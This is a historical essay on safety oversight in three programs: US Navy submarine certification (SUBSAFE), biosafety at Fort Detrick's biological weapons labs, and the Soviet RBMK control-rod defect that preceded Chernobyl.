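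Auditors check both submarines and the organizations that work on them. In a ship audit, they sample the records and installed equipment of one submarine before its trials. In a facility audit, they assess whether a shipyard, contractor or engineering office can produce work that deserves a certificate, and they watch some of the work in progress. They also audit the Navy's own submarine headquarters. Facility audits are meant to catch a decline in a yard's work that might not show up in one submarine's records, even if those records are perfect.

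### Who can stop a certification

In the talk *A Culture of Safety*, retired admiral Eccles (2014) calls the program's division of power a "balanced separation of authorities". A program manager runs the work, a technical authority owns the engineering requirements, and a safety and quality office checks compliance with them. Naval Reactors, by contrast, puts design and safety under a single director.

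Suppose a shipyard fits a new valve in a seawater pipe. The valve holds pressure, but the form that identifies its metal is missing, and sea trials begin on Monday.

- **The program manager** is responsible for cost and schedule, and badly wants to sail on Monday. He must present a complete package of evidence, and it has a gap. He can tell the yard to find the form, test the metal or fit another valve. He cannot decide that the form is unimportant.
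- **The technical authority** decides whether a chemical test of the installed valve would prove the same thing as the missing form. An engineer with formal responsibility for that kind of equipment can also approve an exception in writing, after assessing the risk, and will have to answer for it. This engineer has no delivery date to meet.
- **The safety and quality office** can neither rewrite the requirement nor waive it. It checks that the test took place, that the right people signed the results, and that any exception came from someone entitled to grant it. If the engineer has merely telephoned to say that the valve is fine, the office withholds its agreement. At the next facility audit it can also ask how a valve without papers got into the ship.

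The manager then presents the package to a senior certifying official in front of the engineer and the safety office. Each of them can halt the process until they settle the problem, and the official must hear any dissent. To get the valve to sea without evidence, the manager would need an engineer willing to put a bad exception in writing and a safety office willing to let it pass. On Thresher, the officers who wanted the ship back could decide how much testing was enough.

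The separation is weaker near the top. In 2002 one admiral was in charge of both building new submarines and supporting those in service, so the program managers and the safety office both reported to him. NASA (2002), which studied SUBSAFE for ideas to use in human space flight, still judged the office independent and found that budget pressure hardly affected it: "no certification, no submarine." NASA's team watched audits in progress, but the Navy reviewed the report before publication and chose much of what the team saw.

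### Losses before and after 1963

From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. In the next forty years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, and Sullivan told Congress that the Navy had never lost a certified submarine.

The drop was probably not due to chance. At the old rate the Navy would have lost about thirteen submarines in those forty years, and the probability of losing no more than one would have been well below one in ten thousand. But the figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE, because the earlier period included two world wars and much older submarine designs, and the Navy changed its ships and training in many other ways after 1963.

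Comparing only nuclear submarines removes some of these differences but leaves just two losses, Thresher and Scorpion, neither of them certified. The Navy says Scorpion probably sank for reasons that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. If so, its loss is not evidence that certification works, and the comparison depends on Thresher alone. Scorpion shows that the program spread slowly, since it was at sea without a certificate almost five years after the program began. Data on how many floods certified submarines had, and how their crews recovered, would be better evidence about SUBSAFE than the sinkings are, but Sullivan gave Congress no such data.

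### Complacency in the 1980s

By the mid-1980s the program was slipping. In 1984 the Navy's ship engineering command ordered a review of all of SUBSAFE, and in September 1985 it made the safety and quality office a separate organisation. The new office's audits found discrepancies, and several components inside the SUBSAFE boundary failed or caused incidents. The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a group of experienced submarine specialists to investigate, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made their work more urgent.

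They found that past success had encouraged complacency. People had begun to treat standards as goals and had grown lax about parts of a submarine's configuration, the record of what was installed and how. The program had started to lose the habits it was created to enforce, and the long run without a sinking had helped to hide this. The Navy found the problem before it lost another submarine. But the independent safety office was only created in 1985, so it cannot explain the good record of the previous two decades.

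The arrangement also needs enough skilled people. By 1998 the command was losing about 750 engineers a year. It hired 1,000 by 2002, for a net gain of 300, but Sullivan told Congress that he still worried about its ability to oversee submarine work. Rules about paperwork also cannot guarantee that people fill it out honestly. In the reactor program, crew members aboard USS Hampton invented chemistry readings. Auditors are more likely to catch a false record if they inspect the equipment as well as the forms.

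The Navy keeps the memory of Thresher alive through annual training for its headquarters submarine staff. They watch a video about the loss and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the instructors remind them that people were dying as it collapsed.

### The inquiry records

The public learned much less. People could read the congressional hearings of 1963 and 1964 in US GPO's *The Loss of the USS Thresher Congress Testimony* (1965), but the Navy kept nearly all of the court of inquiry's testimony closed. By April 2020 it had released 19 of more than 1,700 pages, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2020). The volunteer research team had requested the records a year earlier and sued when none arrived. A federal judge ordered the Navy to start releasing them, and the first batch came out that September, 57 years after the sinking. CBS News reported that the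 Navy had still blacked out the test depth.

Naval engineers read the court's findings in 1963 and built its recommendations into their rules, so SUBSAFE did not depend on public access to these records. But outsiders could not check the court's explanation of the sinking while most of its witnesses were alive, and some of the evidence now seems to be missing. Bruce Rule, the acoustic analyst who briefed the court, had used a chart of the sounds from Thresher's last twenty minutes. In November 2021 the Navy released a chart from the same listening system, but Rule said it was the wrong one.

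## Biosafety in the US biological weapons program at Fort Detrick

A mistake at Camp Detrick in Maryland, later Fort Detrick, could put someone in hospital within days or weeks, whereas a bad joint in a submarine could hold for years before anyone learned that it was bad. The US Army opened the camp in 1943 to develop biological weapons. Its staff grew anthrax and other germs in large tanks, and turned germs into aerosols, clouds of particles fine enough to float and be inhaled, to see how well they infected animals. The program favoured germs that could infect people through the air, so the most promising weapons were also the most dangerous to work with.

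*The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* (Vogel, 2021), a dissertation on the program's history, describes a near-disaster in September 1944. A mixture of live anthrax and nutrients overflowed a tank, rose through the vent of an incinerator meant to sterilise the tank's exhaust air, and spread over the ground near an open storm drain. The drain led to a creek, with homes and dairy farms beyond. Three researchers dammed the flow with earth, and a month later the Army secretly commended them.

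An infection showed that germs had escaped, but seldom how. The National Research Council's *Protecting the Frontline in Biodefense Research* (2011) gives figures for 3,921 laboratory infections up to 1974. Known accidents accounted for only 18% of them. For another 41%, the records gave no source or noted only that the person had worked with the germ.

### What the safety director could forbid

In its first years, Detrick's Safety Division worked mainly to keep germs from escaping the camp and to keep the camp's work secret. An outbreak in the neighbouring town of Frederick would have given the program away, so secrecy was a reason to spend money on showers, sewage treatment and incinerators for exhaust air. Inside the laboratories, researchers mostly made their own rules. They got little help from the camp hospital, which in October 1944 failed to diagnose three patients who probably had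 anthrax of the lungs, although all three had been accidentally exposed to airborne anthrax.

Arnold Wedum, a physician with a doctorate in bacteriology, took over the division in 1946 and directed safety at Detrick until 1972. The best evidence for his early years is his own report, *Safety Program at Camp Detrick, 1944 to 1953* (Wedum, 1953), which reviewed the division's work for readers inside the program and which the Army kept secret until 1979. Wedum is a better witness than Rickover was before Congress, because he had no public to impress and admitted a great deal. But he also wanted more staff and equipment, so he had a reason to stress what was missing.

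Wedum was safety director of the Army Chemical Corps's Biological Laboratories. He was not responsible for producing weapons, but he belonged to the same organisation as the scientists whose work he judged, and he had to persuade its leaders to pay for safety equipment. He could order an operation to stop. He wrote that he might let some existing work continue at a known risk if there was definite hope of a remedy, but could not accept a new hazardous operation unless it was adequately safe from the start. On those grounds he was holding up parts of three projects: one to screen bacteria as possible weapons, one to screen viruses and similar microbes, and one to combine several agents.

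Wedum found it harder to use his power over work already under way. Infections persisted mainly in buildings that lacked devices the division already knew to be effective, and the camp had too few engineers to build and fit them. Most outside contractors could not do the job either, because their employees would need vaccinations and might still fall ill. Wedum therefore had to choose between letting more people get sick and shutting down their work. His summary lists no running operation that he shut down. The managers at Portsmouth had faced a similar choice over Thresher's joints and had put the schedule first. Wedum also let much of the work go on, but he stated in writing that employees would fall ill as a result.

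### Measuring ordinary work

Microbiologists had long treated infection as part of the job or as a sign of poor technique. Wedum's staff tested whether good technique was enough. They loaded a piece of equipment with a bacterium they considered harmless, ran it as usual, sampled the air and surfaces around it, and cultured the samples. According to Vogel, they tested blenders, pipettes, centrifuges and other common equipment this way and found that most of it released considerable aerosols. By 1956 Wedum and a colleague, Morton Reitman, were writing that practically every manipulation in a microbiology laboratory did so. If that was true, a careful worker who had no accidents could still become infected, and preventing this required changing the equipment.

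The staff also re-created accidents. Theodor Rosebury, who led the camp's wartime aerosol experiments, caught psittacosis, a lung disease carried by birds, after a faulty vial sprayed germs over his hands. His team repeated the accident in front of a high-speed camera. The work helped show how he had become infected, and the program also used it to estimate the airborne dose that would infect a person. Researchers could use the same data to protect technicians or design bombs, which may be one reason a weapons program supported safety research.

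Microbiologists usually filled pipettes, glass tubes for measuring liquid, by sucking on the end, and sometimes they swallowed the germs. Doctors had described infections from this since the 1890s, and a Navy unit doing related defensive research had banned the practice in 1943. Detrick banned it only in 1950, when it made mechanical pipettors compulsory. In Wedum's report, Reitman wrote that this type of accident, once one of the most frequent, had almost disappeared. But some people kept using their mouths, and the division's bulletin was still reporting the resulting accidents in 1958.

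The best-known remedy was the safety cabinet. In 1948 the division and S. Blickman, a maker of hospital equipment, designed a steel one big enough to enclose a laboratory bench, with a window and openings for the worker's arms. A ventilation system drew air inwards, away from the worker, and passed it through an incinerator or, later, a filter. Detrick had 62 safety cabinets of various designs by 1953. In the simplest, which the division called Class I, the inward flow of air was the only barrier. A Class III cabinet was sealed, and the worker handled everything through attached rubber gloves. To find leaks, staff filled it with Freon and checked it with a detector made for refrigerators.

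When anthrax went into the pilot plant and two other buildings, its hardy spores contaminated workers and their surroundings. Wedum concluded that only a completely closed system of sealed cabinets would contain the most persistent germs. The weakest part of this system was the disinfectant bath through which objects left it, because no known disinfectant killed the spores in a reasonable time. The gloves were the next weakest part.

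The division also tested whether safety equipment kept working once it was in service. Detrick cleaned the exhaust air from some buildings with electrostatic precipitators, which use electric charge to pull out particles. They were supposed to remove 85% but removed only 65 to 78%. They needed inspection every two weeks and cleaning every month, but the maintenance staff had no time for it. In buildings that handled more infectious germs, the camp put two layers of spun glass behind the precipitators. The glass stopped 99% of the test bacteria and did not depend on the staff finding more time for maintenance.

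In July 1951 the camp disconnected two buildings, including the pilot plant, from a tank that kept contaminated water out of the supply, and relied on special valves instead. After someone questioned the valves' reliability, the camp ran three types side by side for 37 days, and only one was still working satisfactorily at the end. Detrick was more willing to take apart a working device, or at least fit a gauge to it, than Portsmouth, where officers had treated a joint's past survival as proof that it was sound.

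Vaccination was meant to protect employees from exposures that the safety equipment did not prevent. By 1953 employees were receiving ten vaccines and six skin tests, and more than 250 people had received all of them. The results were uneven. Nobody at Detrick had caught botulism since work on the toxin began in 1943, but the tularemia vaccine usually made the disease milder without preventing it. Ten people vaccinated against psittacosis had recently been hospitalized with it. Wedum took this to mean that a large enough dose of germs could overwhelm a vaccine.

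### Did the infections fall?

The figures usually cited for Detrick's weapons years, 456 infections and three deaths, come from the Army's 1977 history of the program. They cover only infections identified among people who worked at Detrick, so they leave out exposures that made nobody ill, cases that doctors missed, and infections at the program's other sites. Two of the deaths were from anthrax of the lungs, in 1951 and 1958, and Vogel attributes the third, in 1964, to viral encephalitis.

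*Pandora's Gamble* (Young 2023), a journalist's history of laboratory accidents, reports that more than 145 workers were infected from 1943 to 1950, of whom 70 fell ill in 1944 and 1945. Subtracting Young's figures from each other and from the Army's total gives a rough count of infections by period.

| Period | Infections | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1944–45 | 70 | 70 ÷ 2 = 35 |
| 1946–50 | about 145 − 70 = 75 | 75 ÷ 5 = 15 |
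| 1951–69 | about 456 − 145 = 311 | 311 ÷ 19 ≈ 16 |

The drop in infections after 1945 is not good evidence of learning, because most of the staff left when the war ended. Infection rates per worker would be more useful, but only a rough rate for the whole camp can be calculated. In August 1944 the Safety Division had 86 people, or 4% of everyone at Detrick, so the camp held about 86 ÷ 0.04 = 2,150 people. At 35 infections a year, the annual rate was about 1.6%. The risk was much higher for those who handled germs. Detrick's post surgeon estimated that 13% to 48% of wartime laboratory workers became infected, depending on which organism they studied.

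During the long last period, infections rose to a postwar peak in 1951, as the Korean War brought the program more money and work, and then fell significantly. Wedum credited the new cabinets for the fall and wrote that it seemed possible for the first time to reduce infections "to the vanishing point". He pointed out that everyone in one building had studied brucella, a notoriously infectious bacterium, for 16 months without a case of brucellosis. Most of the remaining infections were in buildings without the new equipment. This comparison is useful, though the equipped buildings also had better supervision.

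Reports of accidents, by contrast, rose. The division recorded 261 from October 1943 to the end of 1951, or about 32 a year. It recorded 52 in 1952 and 27 in the first months of 1953, a rate of at least 80 a year. More people were probably working with germs, and they may also have become more willing to report accidents, since a report brought preventive treatment. Reitman warned that supervisors varied greatly in how conscientiously they reported, so the figures were only indicative. The cabinets were meant to keep accidents from causing infections, and a flask that broke inside one still counted as an accident.

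Wedum's hope of nearly eliminating infections was premature. In early 1960 he told the staff that infections had not decreased in six years. Vogel finds a clear fall only in the 1960s, when Detrick had bought enough sealed cabinets to keep most dangerous work inside them. Without yearly staff numbers, it is hard to know whether the risk per worker fell in the 1950s while the number of infections stayed flat. Still, a lasting drop in infections came more than a decade after Wedum's first cabinet, though he knew what was needed for much of that time.

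The cost of safety cabinets caused part of the delay. In 1961 a simple ventilated cabinet cost $1,000 to $3,000 installed, when a typical American microbiologist earned about $7,000 a year. Sealed cabinets cost more. Wedum wrote in 1960 that using sealed cabinets everywhere would further reduce infections but take money from research, so he recommended them only for selected work. A safety director who did not depend on the program's leaders might have asked for sealed cabinets everywhere and left any refusal to the leaders.

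### The people who got sick

Vaccination was compulsory, which casts doubt on Wedum's claim that employees' willingness to take so many injections proved they trusted their doctors. Vogel found that during the war some workers who objected to experimental vaccines lost their places in the laboratories and pilot plant. The Army classed the injections as protection instead of research. The National Research Council notes that this put them outside the Army's 1962 rule on voluntary, informed consent for research subjects.

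Young starts her account with Sherwood Davis, a sharecropper's son who washed laboratory glassware at Detrick because it paid better than any other job he could find. In November 1950 he entered the camp hospital with a fever that reached 104°F. Young argues that support workers like him had far riskier jobs than most of them knew. Of the 25 people known to have caught tularemia during the war, at least 12 were women, many of them young technicians. One bacteriologist took nine months to recover.

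Counts of infections and deaths also don't show how long some of these illnesses lasted. Seventeen workers caught brucellosis during the war and none died, but at least nine became permanently disabled or needed a medical discharge. Young credits Wedum with much of what laboratories now know about safety and describes his search for the cause of each infection as a personal mission. Her evidence also shows that Detrick gained a good deal of that knowledge by investigating people who had already fallen ill.

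Vogel is more sceptical of the safety system, arguing that it disciplined the staff at least as much as the microbes and that many staff members resisted. Supervisors had to fill in a form for even a minor accident, and in a 1959 survey only 49% of laboratory workers said their supervisors always encouraged reporting one. The division changed its investigation procedures twice in the late 1950s before settling on a promise not to punish anyone for what they reported. Vogel infers that its earlier, more intrusive investigations had led people to hide mistakes. The National Research Council lists reporting without punishment among the program's strengths, but the program seems to have taken well over a decade to adopt it.

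Some of the resistance was understandable, since the cabinets slowed research and the new rules implied that skilled people could no longer rely on their skill to protect them. But it still hindered safety. Wedum complained in 1953 of "passive resistance to safety" among supervisors, and Reitman called the supervisor's attitude the most important factor in preventing accidents.

### How the methods left the camp

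Secrecy made even routine exchanges within the program awkward. The Army began testing live agents at Dugway in Utah in 1951 and opened a production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas in 1953, each with its own safety staff. Wedum's group kept in touch with them by letter and telephone, then held a joint conference in April 1955. Attendees needed a Secret clearance. Detrick's security officer also had to approve each paper, although the listeners worked for the same branch of the Army on the same secrets.

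The meetings became annual. Safety staff from government animal-disease laboratories wanted to attend, so the organisers added unclassified sessions. From 1964 all sessions were unclassified, so people from universities and civilian health agencies could attend too. The conferences eventually led to a professional society, the American Biological Safety Association, founded in 1984.

Detrick had been publishing for much longer. Its engineers described their spun-glass filters in a heating and ventilating journal in October 1951, while the program still kept most of the filters' uses secret. Wedum's group published its aerosol tests and designs for safer equipment in scientific journals. G. Briggs Phillips, a member of the group, visited dozens of laboratories in the United States, Europe and Japan in 1960 and 1961. By the mid-1980s, guidelines from the World Health Organization and the US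 Centers for Disease Control (CDC) matched each germ to a required level of containment, an approach that grew out of Detrick's rules.

The Army was mainly protecting information about what its weapons could do, and it also wanted to avoid the embarrassment of admitting that it was developing them. A paper on leaky syringes revealed little about the weapons or their development. Wedum's full review would have revealed more, because it listed accidents by organism and described the pilot plant's problems. The people of Frederick, who lived downstream, could not read it. Tests in the late 1940s had shown that Detrick's sewage treatment could not reliably kill spores like those of anthrax, so Vogel doubts that anyone would have noticed a small escape during the war.

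Detrick was in some ways more open about laboratory infections than civilian science was. When S. Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike of the University of Texas surveyed American laboratories, some directors were reluctant to share information about their accidents. Wedum's group became one of their main sources of data. Detrick had hundreds of workers, kept systematic records, and had no patients or students to lose. A university laboratory had only a few cases to study and a reputation to protect.

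### Anthrax in the hallway

President Nixon ended the offensive program in 1969, but defensive research continued at Fort Detrick under the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, which inherited the site's experience and much of its approach to safety.

In April 2002 the institute found anthrax spores outside its sealed laboratories, including in a hallway and an office. One worker tested positive for exposure, but nobody fell ill. Army investigators then learned that a senior scientist, Bruce Ivins, had found signs of contamination at a colleague's desk the previous December and cleaned the area with bleach without telling his superiors. This delayed an official response by about four months, even though Fort Detrick had spent decades urging people to report problems. The institute's staff were under great pressure at the time, because they had been examining many samples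 since someone posted anthrax to politicians and journalists in the autumn of 2001. The Justice Department later concluded that Ivins had sent the letters himself, though he died in 2008 before any trial, so his failure to report may not reflect how his colleagues behaved.

The second lapse involved wastewater, an old problem at Detrick. A flood in May 2018 damaged the plant that sterilised the institute's wastewater with steam, and the institute switched to a chemical system. In 2019 CDC inspectors found that the new system did not meet federal standards, that some staff were not following procedures, and that refresher training had lapsed. That July the CDC ordered the institute to stop its work with the most dangerous germs and toxins. The Army said no infectious material had escaped.

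These two episodes, 17 years apart, do not prove that the institute had become less safe than Wedum's Detrick, where people fell ill every year in the 1940s and 1950s and the division would have recorded spores on an office surface as a minor incident. But because good containment and vaccination can keep a lapse from harming anyone, staff can drift from procedure without causing the infections that once alerted Wedum. The institute therefore depended more on people reporting contamination and following rules when nothing seemed wrong.

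The power to stop work had also moved outside the Army. Wedum's own division discovered the weakness in the sewage system, and the Army rebuilt it over several years on its own timetable. No outside body could have closed the laboratories in the meantime. After the anthrax letters, Congress tightened federal control over laboratories that hold dangerous germs, and the CDC could suspend work even at an Army institute. It allowed the institute to resume some work in November 2019 and full operations in March 2020.

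## Soviet RBMK reactors before Chernobyl

Fort Detrick was slow to remove known hazards partly because sealed cabinets cost so much. The Soviet Union's RBMK power reactors had a defect that could have been controlled far more cheaply by preventing operators from fully withdrawing the control rods. Engineers measured the defect in late 1983 and proposed this limit, but nobody imposed it until after Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986.

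The RBMK supplied electricity to the public grid, but the ministry that designed it also built the country's nuclear weapons, and it shared little about the reactor's faults. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from a commission that the Soviet nuclear regulator set up in 1990 under Nikolai Shteynberg. The IAEA's advisers published the commission's report with their own in 1992. The regulator had approved the design and may have been glad to blame the designers, but the commission backed its case with dated letters and technical documents.

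### How the shutdown rods could raise power

The RBMK's core was a stack of graphite 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across. About 1,660 vertical tubes carried fuel and cooling water through it. Graphite slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium, and absorbs few of them. Water absorbs more, so losing water from the core tended to raise the power.

If an RBMK's power rose, more of its cooling water turned to steam, the remaining water absorbed fewer neutrons, and power rose further. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, after the voids that steam bubbles make in the water. A new core held extra absorbers that kept the coefficient slightly negative, but it rose as the fuel burned up and operators removed the absorbers. At the first RBMK, Leningrad Unit 1, measurements that began in 1973 showed it climbing from −0.2 to +5.1 dollars of reactivity, far above the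 one dollar at which power can surge out of control.

The control rods could also remove water. A typical rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing section to keep water out of the channel when operators withdrew the absorber. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite hung in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and the same below. Suppose that nearly all the rods are in this position when someone presses the emergency shutdown button.

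1. The rods start down together at 0.4 metres a second. They have to push through water in narrow channels, so they take 18 seconds to go all the way in.
2. At the top of the core, the absorbers enter and power begins to fall.
3. At the bottom, the graphite pushes out the 1.25 metres of water. The graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than the water did, so reactivity rises there. At 0.4 metres a second, this takes about 3 seconds.
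4. The core is so large that its top and bottom behave almost like separate reactors, especially if xenon has built up between them. Power can surge at the bottom while it falls at the top.
5. The surge boils more water, and the steam adds still more reactivity.

A rod already well into the core did not have this fault, because its graphite had pushed out the water at the bottom and its absorber started working at once. The danger therefore depended on how many rods the operators had left in. Engineers expressed this as the operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of fully inserted rods that would absorb as much as all the partly inserted ones. Calculations after the accident showed that with a margin of 30, an emergency shutdown cut reactivity strongly. With a margin of 15, it removed less than a dollar of reactivity in the first six seconds, and with 7, the rods added reactivity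 for the first eight seconds.

On the night of the accident the margin was about 8 rods, in a reactor with 211. The crew were preparing a test of the electricity supply. Power had dropped almost to zero and xenon was building up, so they had pulled out many rods to bring the power back. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency button. Alarms for excessive power went off three seconds later, and six seconds after that the instruments signalled that fuel channels were breaking.

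The designers first planned safer control rods. Their 1965 draft specified absorbers 7 metres long, enough to cover the whole height of the core, and reserved 68 rods for emergencies. In the final design, the absorbers on most rods were only 5 metres long, and the early reactors had 21 emergency rods.

### Leningrad, 1975

On 30 November 1975 an accident at Leningrad Unit 1 released radioactivity. *Chernobyl*, Shlyakhter and Wilson's article about the effects of Soviet secrecy, calls it a partial meltdown. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. The operators had also been running the reactor with a reactivity margin well below the equivalent of 15 control rods.

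Experts inside the weapons ministry took the design more seriously than the official explanation suggested. A ministry resolution of May 1976 noted that the shutdown system had to work fast enough to outweigh the reactivity added by steam. The Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science behind the RBMK, wanted an additional, faster system. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who later drew up the test programme at Chernobyl, wrote in the trade magazine NEI that a commission had recommended reducing the steam effect, redesigning the rods and installing a fast shutdown system. Dyatlov had been blamed for the disaster and had a strong reason to stress earlier warnings, but the Shteynberg commission's documents confirm the most important recommendation, the fast shutdown system.

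In 1976 the designers decided to raise the fuel's enrichment from 1.8% to 2% uranium-235 and to add automatic control of power in separate parts of the core. The steam effect still approached five dollars of reactivity as the fuel burned up, and the reactors still lacked the fast shutdown system. Dyatlov says that the ministry's scientific council also set a much lower limit on the steam effect, and that the designers then forgot it. The designers left the effect so large partly for economic reasons, since they wanted to get as much energy as possible from each load of fuel.

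According to the Shteynberg commission, nobody told those in charge of operating RBMK plants what had really caused the accident. The IAEA's advisers also found that Chernobyl's operating staff did not know the nature or causes of that accident.

### Chernobyl Unit 1 and Ignalina, 1982 and 1983

In September 1982 fuel failed in Chernobyl's Unit 1. The IAEA's advisers treat this accident and the one at Leningrad as signs of major weaknesses in the RBMK, and conclude that the two led to very limited changes at most. Shlyakhter and Wilson list the Unit 1 accident among the precursors that the industry failed to study or describe to all its engineers. But neither work links it to the control rods, so it is much weaker evidence of a missed warning about the shutdown system than the events of 1983.

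In November and December 1983, engineers starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina, in Lithuania, found that inserting the control rods could add reactivity. Engineers starting up Chernobyl Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded, measured the same effect that winter. The start-up teams proposed preventing some rods from being fully withdrawn, removing the water below the graphite, and cooling the rod channels with only a thin film of water.

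The Kurchatov Institute understood that this was dangerous. In a letter of 23 December 1983, its experts warned that an emergency shutdown after a drop to half power might add reactivity. They thought a more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. They wanted new rods, a careful study of how the existing ones behaved in accidents, and a limit on how many rods could be fully withdrawn until the new ones were ready. The Shteynberg commission thought these steps might have prevented the disaster.

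The chief designer's institute answered on 2 February 1984. It recommended that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 of the 211 rods and keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core. This was a weak remedy, because 61 rods inserted half a metre into a 7-metre core are equivalent to only about four fully inserted rods (61 × 0.5 ÷ 7 ≈ 4). The commission put the resulting margin at three to five rods, well below the 15 at which existing procedures required operators to shut the reactor down.

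Neither the new rods nor the limit was introduced. Dyatlov says that a new rod design was ready by December 1984. That same month a government council approved measures to bring the RBMKs partly into line with safety rules, but the experts who drafted them had ignored some of the characteristics that mattered in the 1986 accident. Many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the rods would add power could never occur.

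The designers may have seen the problem even earlier. In February 1977 the chief designer proposed that an emergency signal should also drive the reactor's short control rods up into the bottom of the core. The commission describes this as a way to offset the reactivity that the other rods added. Most RBMKs, including Chernobyl Unit 4, never received the change.

### Who knew, and who could act

Shlyakhter and Wilson write that the industry failed to tell engineers and operators about the RBMK's weaknesses. But the IAEA's advisers write that the chief designer passed the Ignalina finding to the other RBMK plants and promised design changes. Both accounts can be largely right, because a letter to a plant's managers may not reach its operators.

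Managers, or at least their technical staff, presumably saw the designer's letter. Some people at Chernobyl must have known about the effect anyway, since a start-up team had measured it there. But operators worked from written procedures. The procedures for Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4 date from 1984, the year of the letter, but did not include the recommended limit. They described the margin as a way to keep power even across the core. The Shteynberg commission found that, until the accident, RBMK operators did not know that the shutdown system depended on the margin.

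The letter may also have given managers too little information. According to the commission, it said that the designer intended to restrict rod withdrawal. A manager who read this could have expected a new rule and waited for it.

Dyatlov testified that he had not known of earlier accidents at reactors of the same type. This is plausible for the Leningrad accident, whose causes the ministry kept from other plants, but less so for the fuel failure at his own plant four years before the disaster. As deputy chief engineer, he was closer to management than to the operators, so if he really did not know, it suggests that even senior staff did not hear everything.

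Secrecy explains the failures after Leningrad better than those after Ignalina. After Leningrad, the ministry did not tell the people running other plants what had happened, and it left most of the design problem unsolved. After Ignalina, the designer gave the plants some information but did not change the rods, and nobody made the temporary limit binding. By early 1984 everyone with the authority to change the rods knew about the defect, so more openness within the industry would have helped only if it had led someone to insist on a remedy.

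Telling the operators might still have brought out more evidence. Dyatlov recalled that alarms for excessive power had sometimes gone off just after earlier emergency shutdowns, and that the operators could not explain them and dismissed them as false. An operator who knew of the Ignalina finding would have had good reason to report such an alarm. In 1987 V. P. Volkov, who led RBMK safety research at the Kurchatov Institute, criticised the ministry that ran the plants for paying too little attention to repeated unusual signals of this kind. The two men were on different sides of the dispute over blame, which makes the story more credible, although the slow power recorders did not capture the surges.

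### Two ministries and a weak regulator

A 1966 government decree divided responsibility for the RBMK between two ministries. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the weapons ministry, was responsible for the reactor's design, the research behind it and its fuel. The Ministry of Power was responsible for the overall design of the power stations and for running them. Below the ministries, the Kurchatov Institute was scientific manager, another institute was chief designer of the reactor, and a third designed the rest of the station.

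At Chernobyl, only people who did not have to run the reactor could redesign its rods. Rickover had taken posts in two agencies to avoid this kind of division. The procedures allowed a plant to tighten its own rules for keeping power even, but only if the scientific manager and the chief designer agreed. The Shteynberg commission concluded that nobody was responsible for the safety of the whole plant, although everyone was responsible for part of the work.

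Until 1984 the Soviet nuclear regulator was a division of the weapons ministry, and afterwards it still belonged to the same state authorities that built nuclear plants and sold their electricity. In May 1975 it approved the safety report for Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4. The rules required the designers to list every violation and get permission for each, but they listed none. The commission later found that the design had broken nine articles of the nuclear safety rules, including one that required the emergency button to stop the chain reaction quickly and reliably. A regulator with its own experts could have checked the control rods against this article without relying on the designers to report the violation.

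The design documents also show how much the designers wanted to keep the electricity flowing. They rejected the usual practice of dropping control rods quickly into the core at an emergency signal, because each plant supplied a large share of the local grid. In most emergencies, their system would instead lower the power in a controlled way and keep the plant running. Only a total loss of electrical power to the plant would bring all the rods down.

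Operators had to provide much of the protection that the machinery lacked. When the flow of water feeding the reactor fell, for example, they had to change a protection setting by hand. US experts criticised the Savannah River weapons reactors for relying similarly on operators. A. K. Kalugin of the Kurchatov Institute wrote in 1990 that years of running military reactors without accidents had convinced designers that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety. The Soviet weapons complex had a worse safety record than his remark might suggest. Shlyakhter and Wilson mention an accident at Kyshtym in 1957 and high radiation doses among workers at the Chelyabinsk weapons site. Some data on those doses came out only decades later.

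### From blaming the operators to blaming the design

On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, Volkov wrote to the director of the Kurchatov Institute, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the core's design had caused it, not the operators' actions. He soon sent the same explanation to the country's leaders. By the end of the month, a group of experts from the Ministry of Power had also named the rods, the steam effect and the low margin as causes. But in June a government council met twice under Aleksandrov and blamed the accident on staff errors alone. Aleksandrov's institute had supervised the science behind the reactor, so he was judging its work. Dyatlov says that Volkov was soon on a disability pension.

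In August, Soviet experts told the IAEA meeting in Vienna that the main cause was an extremely improbable combination of rule violations. They did not mention the defect in the rods. The IAEA's advisers found the explanation plausible and based their first report, INSAG-1, on it. Valery Legasov, who had led the Soviet team, later told the Soviet Academy of Sciences, "I did not lie in Vienna; but I did not tell the whole truth." Soviet citizens learned even less, because their government classified the report it had given to foreigners.

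The 1992 revision, INSAG-7, cleared the operators of several charges besides the false one about running below 700 megawatts.

- **Disconnecting the emergency cooling system.** The rules allowed this with the chief engineer's permission, which the crew had. The advisers still thought that leaving it off for about 11 hours showed a poor attitude to safety.
- **Running all eight main pumps.** No rule forbade it, although some of the pumps exceeded their flow limits.
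- **Blocking the automatic shutdown that followed the loss of both turbines.** The procedures required this at low power. In 1986 the advisers had written that this shutdown would have saved the reactor. By 1992 they thought it might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner, because it would have sent in the same rods.

The advisers upheld two other criticisms of the crew, that it had let the margin fall below 15 and that it had changed the test on the spot, running it at 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700. They still considered the operators' critical actions "most ill judged".

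Dyatlov rejected most of the remaining criticism. He wrote that the crew had pressed the emergency button calmly, to shut the reactor down at the end of the test, and that they could not see the margin fall to 8. The advisers partly agreed about the margin. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes, and no alarm sounded when the margin fell too low. But the crew had also run the reactor for several hours on 25 April with a margin below 15, and the Shteynberg commission assumed they had done so knowingly.

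The commission's stronger argument for mainly blaming the design was that a reactor could reach much the same state with no mistake by its crew. After an automatic reduction from full power, xenon could bring a permitted margin of 26 below 15 in about an hour. The procedures then required an immediate shutdown, which could have set off the same explosion.

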